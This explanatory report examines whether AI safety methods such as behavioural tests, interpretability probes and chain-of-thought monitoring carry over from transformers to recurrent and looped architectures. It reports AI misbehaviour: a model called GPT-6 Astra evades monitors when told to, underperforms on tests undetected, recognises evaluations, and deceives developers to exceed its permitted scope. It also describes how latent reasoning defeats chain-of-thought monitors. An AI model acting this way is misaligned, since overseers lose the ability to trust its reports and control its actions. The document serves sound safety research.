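The average also hides a difference between simple and complex features. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but the best matches were mostly simple features, such as one for a punctuation mark or a prefix. The correlations for more complex features were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so architecture isn't the main reason. A feature that indicated deception would presumably be complex, and the evidence for a match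 is weakest for complex features. Sparse autoencoders also miss some features, and Wang and colleagues warn that the missing ones may differ more between models.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic difference between a small Mamba and a small Pythia, though Nagaraj describes the result as preliminary. On Nagaraj's measure of overlap, 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features scored towards the upper end of the scale. Wang and colleagues found a wide range of matches, so Nagaraj's measure may not distinguish good matches from mediocre ones.

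A larger survey, *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024), tested 43 models from ten families on about 7,700 sentences with known grammatical properties. It measured how much each property affected the distances between sentences in each model's internal representations. Release date and model family best explained which models were alike, and the type of architecture added little. But the only designs without attention were Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. With so few families sharing an architecture, differences attributed to family may have been caused by architecture.

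### The same task by different steps

Researchers can also compare circuits, the sequences of internal steps a network uses to perform a task. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tiny version of the phone-book task. A model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then sees "C" again and must answer "3".

Transformers usually solve this by induction, which takes two layers. At "3", the first layer records that the token before it was "C". When "C" appears again, the second layer finds the position with that record and copies the "3".

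To find out where each design stores the link, Arora and colleagues changed the first "C" to another letter, which made the models fail. They then replaced the model's internal numbers at one position, just before the second layer, with those it had computed for the original text. If this restored the right answer, that position held the information the model needed. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest models, with 32 pairs to remember.

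| Design | Original text | Restored at the "3" | Restored at the final "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based (linear attention with short convolutions) | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 85% | 1% | 85% |

Mamba and DeltaNet did fairly well on the task but didn't store the link at the "3". Their first layer had computed the answer before the second layer started, so a researcher who expected the transformer's mechanism would have looked in the wrong place.

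On closer inspection, Mamba seemed less different from a transformer. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few before it. This convolution linked the letter to its number, and without it Mamba couldn't learn the task. Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit in their Mamba model, which had been trained on ordinary text. A convolution there combined the two tokens, but wrote them into memory one position later than the researchers would have expected from a transformer.

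Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, whereas Arora and colleagues stress that similar accuracy can hide substantial differences. Both claims are right, but at different levels of detail. In an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad distinguishes weak universality, where networks share only the high-level procedure, from strong universality, where they also share the lower-level parts that carry it out. The induction results support weak universality and count against strong universality.

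A model's components can also affect which procedure it learns. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's short convolutions, it learned a two-layer method like the transformer's on a harder version of the task, in which a key and its value needn't be next to each other. These were tiny models trained on artificial text, and a large model may well use several methods at once.

### Does the training text explain the similarity?

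Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, which may explain why their representations are similar. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite work that attributes similar representations mainly to overlapping datasets and similar tasks.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that some similarity between models requires hardly any learning. In every model the paper examined, the representations of the numbers from 0 to 999 contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text.

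A more demanding test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its representation. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens, using two optimisers, Muon and AdamW. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Design | Last digit, Muon | Last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule with gates) | 77.8 | 69.7 |
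| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

The LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but the classifier couldn't use it. In a repeating pattern, numbers ending in 3 have a different average position from numbers ending in 4. If the numbers within each group are spread much more widely than the group averages, the groups overlap and no classifier of this kind can separate them.

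Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how common each number was. The transformer still developed the repeating pattern, but its last-digit score fell to chance. So number frequencies alone are enough to produce the repeating pattern, but the usable structure depends on how numbers occur with words and with each other.

The modern recurrent models learned that structure from the same text as the transformer, and which design did best depended on the optimiser. The old LSTM could learn it too once Fu and colleagues added residual connections. The same change reduced the loss most in the step-by-step conversion of an old LSTM into an xLSTM. This supports the view that deep networks with good signal flow learn similar representations, but not that all networks trained on the same data do.

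Models with different architectures may also make similar predictions for most words because they have all learned the same simple statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) followed transformers, Mamba and RWKV through training, using over 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models went through the same phases of behavior, whichever of two datasets they trained on. Three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in their predictions for individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Models can still differ in the small remainder, where harder reasoning might show.

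Even if the similarity comes from the training text, it can still be useful. A developer who replaced the transformer with a recurrent network would probably train it on much the same text, and could expect many of the same features. A system that learned mainly from video and its own actions, as LeCun proposes, might share fewer of them. The closest evidence comes from comparing language models with image models, whose representations are much less similar.

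### Translating embeddings and sharing mistakes

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's embeddings into the other's. Similarly, two maps of the same cities, with the names removed and one map rotated, can be lined up using only the distances between cities. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings between models without any examples of the same text in both. The results came close to the second model's own embeddings of those texts. This is a security risk because a thief who has only a database of embeddings can extract sensitive information about the original documents.

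Successful translation is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the translator has to get each embedding approximately right. But Jha and colleagues illustrate this with one model based on T5 and one based on BERT. Both are transformers, so the result provides little evidence about recurrent networks.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models picking among those options at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were correlated, and more strongly for models that were accurate, came from the same developer, or shared a base architecture.

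The effect of architecture is hard to isolate here, because models with the same base architecture may also share training data or even starting weights. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove similar reasoning. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. The correlation still matters, because a second model is less useful for checking the first if it tends to make the same mistakes.

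### Shared concepts and different goals

Even a perfect match between two models' features wouldn't show that the models have the same goals. Both could have a feature that is active when a user is confused, but one might respond by explaining more clearly and the other by exploiting the confusion. Neighbour scores and feature matching wouldn't detect this difference because they don't measure how a feature affects the output.

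Features can differ in important ways even within one architecture. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models together. They modified it to reserve some features for each model alone. The modified crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All of these models are transformers, so the differences probably come from their data and later training. An average similarity score could easily miss them, because a few distinctive features hardly change an average over thousands.

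## Which safety methods would survive a change of architecture?

Tests of behaviour would survive almost any change of architecture, because they need only a system that takes inputs and produces outputs. Monitoring a model's chain of thought is the method most at risk, because a model that reasons without writing out its steps leaves little to read. Preference training and the tools for inspecting a network's internals would probably survive a switch to different kinds of layers, but nobody knows how well they would work on a system that learns differently.

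Which safety methods survive depends largely on the size of the change. A developer who replaces attention with Mamba layers can keep the deep stack of layers, the training text and the training method. Latent reasoning may keep the layers unchanged and move only part of the reasoning out of the text. A system that learned mainly from its own actions and kept learning after release would change nearly everything.

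### What each method relies on

A behavioural test puts a system in a situation, such as being asked for dangerous help, and records what it does. The same test can run on a transformer or a recurrent network, but the score may not mean the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in today's chatbots might not predict how another kind of system treats its users. And if a system keeps learning after the test, its behaviour can change, so the result may no longer apply.

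These tests also assume that a system behaves the same way outside the test. Developers check this partly by reading what the model writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates would have been much harder to estimate without written reasoning, so behavioural tests depend on readable reasoning more than they seem to.

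In preference training, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that get high ratings more likely. This requires adjustable weights, which every network compared so far has. But two designs could learn different things from the same ratings, such as being honest or only sounding honest. The features that transformers and recurrent models share make a large difference less likely when both learn from the same text, but don't rule it out.

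Interpretability tools need internal features that a fairly simple procedure can find, and chain-of-thought monitoring needs reasoning written as text.

| Method | After a swap of layers | With latent reasoning | In a wholly different learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Work as before | Work, but it is harder to tell when a model recognises a test | Can run, but scores may not predict the same behaviour |
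| Preference training | Works as before | Works on answers, but people can't rate reasoning they can't read | Depends on whether ratings can change the system, and how it generalises |
| Reading and steering internal features | Mostly works in small models, but researchers must trace circuits again | May work, and matters more | Unknown |
| Monitoring chain of thought | Works if hard tasks still require writing | Weakens as the hidden steps increase | Fails if the system doesn't reason in text |

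### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

The entries on swapping layers have some experimental support. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three tools developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, with few changes.

The first tool, steering, pushes a model towards a behaviour by changing its internal numbers while it runs. The researchers collect multiple-choice questions on which one answer shows the behaviour, such as resisting a shutdown, and the other doesn't. They then compute

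v = average of h when the model gives the first answer − average of h when it gives the second

where h is the running list of numbers at one layer. Adding a multiple of v to h should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.20. Steering barely affected some behaviours, such as flattery, in either model. At about 7 billion weights, RWKV also responded less than a transformer to steering for some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

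Recurrent models also offered a new place to intervene, their hidden state. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, just before it answered, altered its hidden state using the difference between the states produced by "Use French" and "Write in English". The model wrote the story in French. Steering both the hidden state and the activations passed between layers worked slightly better than steering either alone.

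Another tool, the tuned lens, translates the numbers at each layer into a guess at the next word, so researchers can see how a prediction develops. It worked on both recurrent designs, and the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. The lens relies on residual connections, the same component that did most to improve the old LSTM.

The last experiment is the closest to a safety problem. For each of 11 kinds of question, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice, and tested whether it could still pick out the truth on hard questions with Bob. They also tried to detect the Bob cases by flagging unusual internal activity. The scores below give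 the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the truth, difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Finding the truth, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Flagging Bob cases, difference of averages | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flagging Bob cases, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

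The overall level of the scores matters more than the small differences between the columns. A probe at 0.78 ranks a false answer above a true one about a fifth of the time. The average also hides wide variation between tasks. In Mamba, the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but did no better than guessing on two kinds of arithmetic. The transformer's results followed the same pattern, so the tools transferred to Mamba with the same weaknesses.

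Paulo and colleagues didn't test circuit-tracing tools. Those tools are the most likely to need rebuilding, since Arora and colleagues found that Mamba and transformers can do the same task through different circuits. Paulo and colleagues also used small models, whose "deception" was an error that the experimenters had installed with a keyword. A large model that had learned to mislead people for its own reasons might be much harder to read in either architecture.

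### Why a transformer has to write

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can work far better than watching only actions and final outputs. Some actions, such as deleting a company's files, are visible without the reasoning, but a model that deliberately did bad research could look just like one that did its best and failed. Several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Their chains of thought were one of the few sources investigators could use to reconstruct what had happened, a policy expert told Kahn for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (2026).

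*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with contributors from several leading laboratories, gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may appear in its text. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could remove this tendency. Second, some tasks are too hard for a transformer to solve without writing out its reasoning.

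The second reason is that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in a single pass. No layer can send its results back to earlier layers, so the model can reason further from them only by writing them out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers would need ten passes and would have to write down its progress between them, which would give a monitor nine chances to notice the plan.

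Monitoring can still fail. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning or use words in a sense no reader could work out, and that some dangerous acts may not need much thought. The argument shows only that some of the reasoning on hard tasks must pass through the text, and that models trained on human writing tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

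The argument should mostly still hold if Mamba layers replace attention, because a stack of them probably has the same limit on steps. Older recurrent networks don't have this limit, so in principle one could go on reasoning silently while it wrote about something else. The simplified memory that lets modern recurrent models train in parallel also makes them easier to monitor in this respect.

### Reasoning without text

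Latent reasoning gives a network more steps before it has to write. Korbak and colleagues cite two lines of research on it. In work by Hao and colleagues (2024), the network reuses its final list of numbers as its next input, without turning it into a word first. The other line is looped models, such as Parcae. If a model has ℓ layers and runs k of them r times, the longest chain of steps before it writes anything is

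depth = ℓ + (r − 1) × k

Depth is the amount of sequential computation a model can do between readable outputs, counting a layer each time it runs. A model with four layers, two of which run three times, has a depth of 8. With 100 layers, 50 of which run twice, the depth is 150. If those 50 ran 64 times, it would be 3,250, and the plan that took 1,000 layers of processing would fit inside a single pass, without the model writing anything down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a way to measure this depth.

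On this measure, looping matters only because it adds depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, and might be slightly easier. Raschka likewise notes that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model with more hidden steps may just need to write less, as a bigger model would.

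Loops are easier to add than layers. A deeper ordinary model takes longer to train and its depth is fixed afterwards, whereas a looped model can train mostly with a few loops and run with more. The post's example is Huginn, a small research model that could use 64 loops at run time although it had rarely used that many in training. Parcae's gains levelled off near the number of loops used in training, so it is unclear how many extra loops would help a large model.

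Monitors might recover some of what they lose. When a model trains with a varying number of loops, its state after every loop has to be good enough to produce a word. A reader of the post decoded the word after each loop of Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion weights, and found that more than 95 per cent of the words were the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the rest, where the extra loops changed the word. But the reader found that many of the changes were only in phrasing, and that seeing what changed often doesn't explain why. A series of single-word guesses is also much less informative than a paragraph of reasoning.

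Another option is to train a second model to translate the hidden reasoning into text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists this as an alternative to keeping the reasoning readable. However, the original model doesn't use the translation to reach its answer, so a translation error doesn't affect the answer the way a wrong intermediate result in a transformer's written reasoning can. Someone therefore has to check the translator separately.

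### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with looped layers. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the company's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

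OpenAI's system card for Astra, published days later, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did worse too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

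Two changes in the model seem to have caused this. Astra could do far more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the tasks it could complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take a person. Astra could also control what it wrote in its chain of thought much better than earlier models, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. The trade publication Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

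When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside text that appeared to be about something else. If that is right, harder tasks remain easier to monitor than simpler ones because they still require a chain of thought.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's count could be lower because the monitor missed more of its violations. If the monitor had caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious violations and only 37 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. A drop in detection that large is unlikely, because the flagged category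 consists largely of visible actions, such as deleting data or disabling a safeguard. The objection is much stronger for subtler misbehaviour. OpenAI accepts in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

### Was the architecture or the training to blame?

The published evidence points more to training than to architecture as the cause of Astra's increased control over its chain of thought, but doesn't rule out architecture. The increase occurred especially during reinforcement learning, when the architecture stays the same. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't cause it, and fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly. Pachocki said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

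Korbak and colleagues describe several ways training could have this effect in an ordinary transformer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its written reasoning in clear English. Penalising long reasoning teaches it to skip steps. Rewarding answers that look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, adds that changes in data or continued scaling might also weaken monitoring.

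However, OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only the model's control over its chain of thought. It doesn't say what caused the increase in what Astra can do without one, and extra depth is an obvious candidate. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an earlier study of open models, in which 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning. Taken at face value, twice the depth would give

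2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

times the length, more than half of AISI's tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. So "within a factor of two" is less reassuring than it sounds.

This calculation is only suggestive. The post's writer, who worked on that study, isn't confident in the figure of 1.3. Repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. And Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, but the tests compared it with Sol, whose depth OpenAI hasn't published. If Sol was already nearly as deep as Astra, the loops can explain little.

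OpenAI also found that as Astra became able to do more without writing, it became better at controlling what it wrote. If extra depth helped Astra do more without writing, and that in turn helped it control what it wrote, the architecture would be an indirect cause of both changes. OpenAI says it is still investigating. It could learn a lot by running Astra with fewer loops and repeating the tests, although a model that had always trained with loops might do badly with fewer for unrelated reasons. A cleaner but much more expensive test would be to put an unlooped model of the same size through the same reinforcement learning.

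Whatever the cause in this case, Greenblatt's worry about looped models remains. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his point that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for its depth that happened to be set low.

### Does research on today's models apply to general AI?

Some alignment researchers expect most current work to remain useful even if the first dangerous AI is not a language model. Behavioural tests and the software for running them would carry over directly. They argue that tools that break a network's activity into a few active features should work on any general system, because each task needs only a small part of what such a system knows. Researchers could also repeat experiments such as training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether auditors can find it. This requires only a system that people can train.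 Well-aligned language models could also help build and supervise whatever replaces them.

The same researchers concede that work on chain of thought would transfer poorly. They also see a deeper risk that a new kind of system might generalise from its training in a different way, so that the old experiments could still be run but their results would no longer predict much.

Thane Ruthenis took nearly the opposite view in December 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He argues that the fear about general AI concerns systems that model the world, pursue goals and can secretly plot to achieve them, as people can. He agrees with optimists that language models show no such plotting, but concludes that they are not on the way to general AI. In his view, the limits that keep them safe also keep them from inventing whole new fields of science, so a developer who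 removes those limits to gain the ability also loses the safety. He compares studying language models to align general AI to studying gorillas' brains to win moral debates with humans.

His most concrete worry is that a researcher will correctly conclude that current models are safe, then find a small change to the architecture that makes them more capable but removes a property the safety argument relied on, and nobody will go back to check. Looping fits this description well. The case for monitoring rests on the small number of steps a transformer can take before it writes, and each extra loop raises that number. Astra only partly fits, because OpenAI did check and published the bad news.

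Critics in the comments thought Ruthenis had overstated his case. One put the chance at about 15 per cent that language models would become powerful enough to automate research while still being unable to plot without writing their plans down. Another thought this much more likely, because laboratories favour designs that train in parallel, and these can do only limited reasoning in one pass. That argument also applies to Mamba, but Astra's results have weakened it, since Astra can do much more without writing than its predecessors could. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, but maintained his main point that we may learn little about the limits of general AI from the limits of current models.

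Later events also weaken Ruthenis's sharp division between the two kinds of system. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra sometimes deceived software developers to reach targets outside its permitted scope. This looks like the goal-directed plotting that he said language models lacked. Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that the situation might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. But if language models already plot in some circumstances, then by his own standard they provide relevant data. He had also limited his reassurance to the training methods of 2023, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. One could therefore read Astra as an example of the change he predicted, in which a new method removes an old guarantee.

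To help decide between the two views, researchers could install a hidden goal in a transformer, a hybrid, an attention-free model and a looped model, and give auditors only methods developed on the transformer. If the auditors found the goal about equally often in all four, the case that safety methods transfer would be much stronger, at least for designs that still learn from text. If they found it only in the transformer, even replacing some of a transformer's layers would make current research unreliable.

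Ruthenis's claim is more about what models can do than about their architecture, so it needs a different test. Before each new generation of models, researchers could write down how well they expect their probes and behavioural tests to work on it, then compare these predictions with the results. A gradual decline in performance would favour those who expect the methods to transfer, because researchers could measure the decline and correct for it. A sudden failure as models became able to plan without writing would favour Ruthenis, even if the architecture hadn't changed.

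Safety methods would be hardest to carry over to a system that never stops learning. Current methods have rarely been tried on such systems, because they were developed on models with frozen weights. Researchers could build a small continually learning system now and check whether a test from its first week still predicts its behaviour after months of new experience.

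## Could developers choose a safer architecture, and at what cost?

If many designs can reach general AI, developers could pick one that is easier to inspect or less likely to pursue goals of its own. That choice would probably require more compute. Transformers with most of their connections removed are much easier to inspect, but they currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. "Scientist AI", proposed by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, changes how a system learns rather than its architecture, and the published case for it doesn't include a measurement of how much extra compute it would need.

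### Constant and growing costs

If a safer design has the same scaling exponent as the ordinary one, it needs a constant multiple of the compute to match its performance. If the safer design's exponent is lower, that multiple grows with scale.

Suppose two safer designs both need twice the ordinary compute in small experiments. The first has the ordinary scaling exponent, so it still needs twice the compute at larger scales. The second falls behind as fast as the old LSTM did, so the multiple of ordinary compute it needs grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in its own compute. Only this growth rate comes from measurements, and the starting factor of 2 is an assumption.

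| Increase in the safer design's compute | Cost multiple, same exponent | Cost multiple, lower exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 2 | 3.8 |
| 100 times | 2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 14 |
| 10,000 times | 2 | 26 |

At the bottom of the table, a $1 billion training run would match an ordinary run costing $500 million with the first design and about $38 million with the second. Keeping up with a growing rival would be even harder. If the rival's compute grew 10,000-fold, a developer using the second design would need about 70 times as much compute as the rival.

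These multiples can also be expressed as delays. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with the same budget as its rivals but a cost multiple of k is behind by

delay = ln k / ln 4.1 years

which is about six months for a multiple of 2 and 2.3 years for a multiple of 26. A company might accept the first delay. The second is longer than the whole period in which hybrids grew from 8 billion weights to 550 billion. Small experiments at a single size can't tell a developer which of the two it faces, since both designs start with the same multiple.

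### Would competition allow it?

The standard objection to choosing a safer design is that competition selects the cheapest one. If one company uses a design that costs twice as much, a rival can spend the same money on a more capable model or charge less for an equal one. Having many workable designs doesn't solve this problem. With more designs, it is more likely that at least one is both capable and easy to inspect, but less likely that this one is also the cheapest. If cost were unrelated to ease of inspection, the cheapest of ten designs would have only a one in ten chance of being the easiest to inspect.

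But companies don't choose architectures on compute alone. MiniMax returned to full attention, even though it takes more compute, because its hybrids reasoned less well. A company might also spend more on a design whose failures its engineers can diagnose. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping in GPT-6 Astra to keep its reasoning legible, but monitoring Astra still became harder, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company could probably bear a small constant cost and stay competitive, but it is much less likely to volunteer to spend 26 times as much as its rivals.

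Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that competitive pressure may make developers less cautious, which makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Bengio founded LawZero, the non-profit that develops Scientist AI. LawZero says its non-profit status insulates it from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That protects the research, but companies will still decide whether to use the result.

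### Transformers with most connections removed

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to thousands of slots, so researchers struggle to trace how the model reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

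Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other component frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the quotation ends.

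The group could predict these circuits' mistakes, which is the best evidence that it understood them. One circuit detects whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The group expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists also caused this error in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

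*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Explaining each weight still doesn't explain the whole model. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The components of the bracket circuit had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, too many to trace easily without knowing the task beforehand. More capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

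Weight sparsity changes the architecture, or at least constrains it. Gao and colleagues fix the number of connections in advance, and training determines which ones remain. The model is still trained to predict the next token. The researchers mention other designs with a similar aim, including one by Elhage and colleagues (2022) that keeps most neurons inactive and one by Friedman and colleagues (2023) whose circuits resemble short programs.

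The factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to using the models as well as training them. Hardware accounts for part of it. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered weights break up the blocks. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip couldn't recover all of it, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

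If the multiple stayed constant, it would mean a delay of roughly three to five years. Nobody knows whether it would, because Gao and colleagues didn't measure how the multiple changes with scale. Encouragingly, when they made a model wider but kept the same number of non-zero weights, it became both more capable and easier to read. But they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. At the current multiple, a sparse model at that level would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations, or 17 to 170 times the usual estimate for MiniMax-M2.

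Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to replace ordinary ones at the frontier, and suggest using them to study ordinary models instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they switched the sparse model's signal from a double quotation mark to a single one and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A sparse model that covered only a narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable. The company could also keep selling its ordinary model, which would largely avoid the problem of competition.

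### An AI system without goals

LawZero says agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety can follow from honesty, and that developers can make an AI honest by changing the training objective.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two features of current training. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding a model for pleasing people gives it an incentive to influence them. The paper proposes changing both the training data and the objective.

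An ordinary model that trains on a manufacturer's leaflet learns to write "this battery is safe". Scientist AI's data would instead record that the manufacturer said so on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the battery is safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of batteries are safe, and that manufacturers make the claim for 99 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. Then

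P(safe | claim) = (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92

so the claim barely changes the estimate. A direct measurement, which the data would record as a fact, could change it much more. Someone still has to build the program that converts ordinary text into this form, since Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must do.

The objective rewards the system for explaining a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. The system may predict that publishing a forecast would move a market, but training must not favour forecasts because they move it. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards particular outcomes in the world. When the system needs to act, separate code that people can audit chooses the actions. A guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would increase the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

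The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance ≤ C × R

If a huge number of randomly initialised networks were sorted into groups by loss, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

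Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

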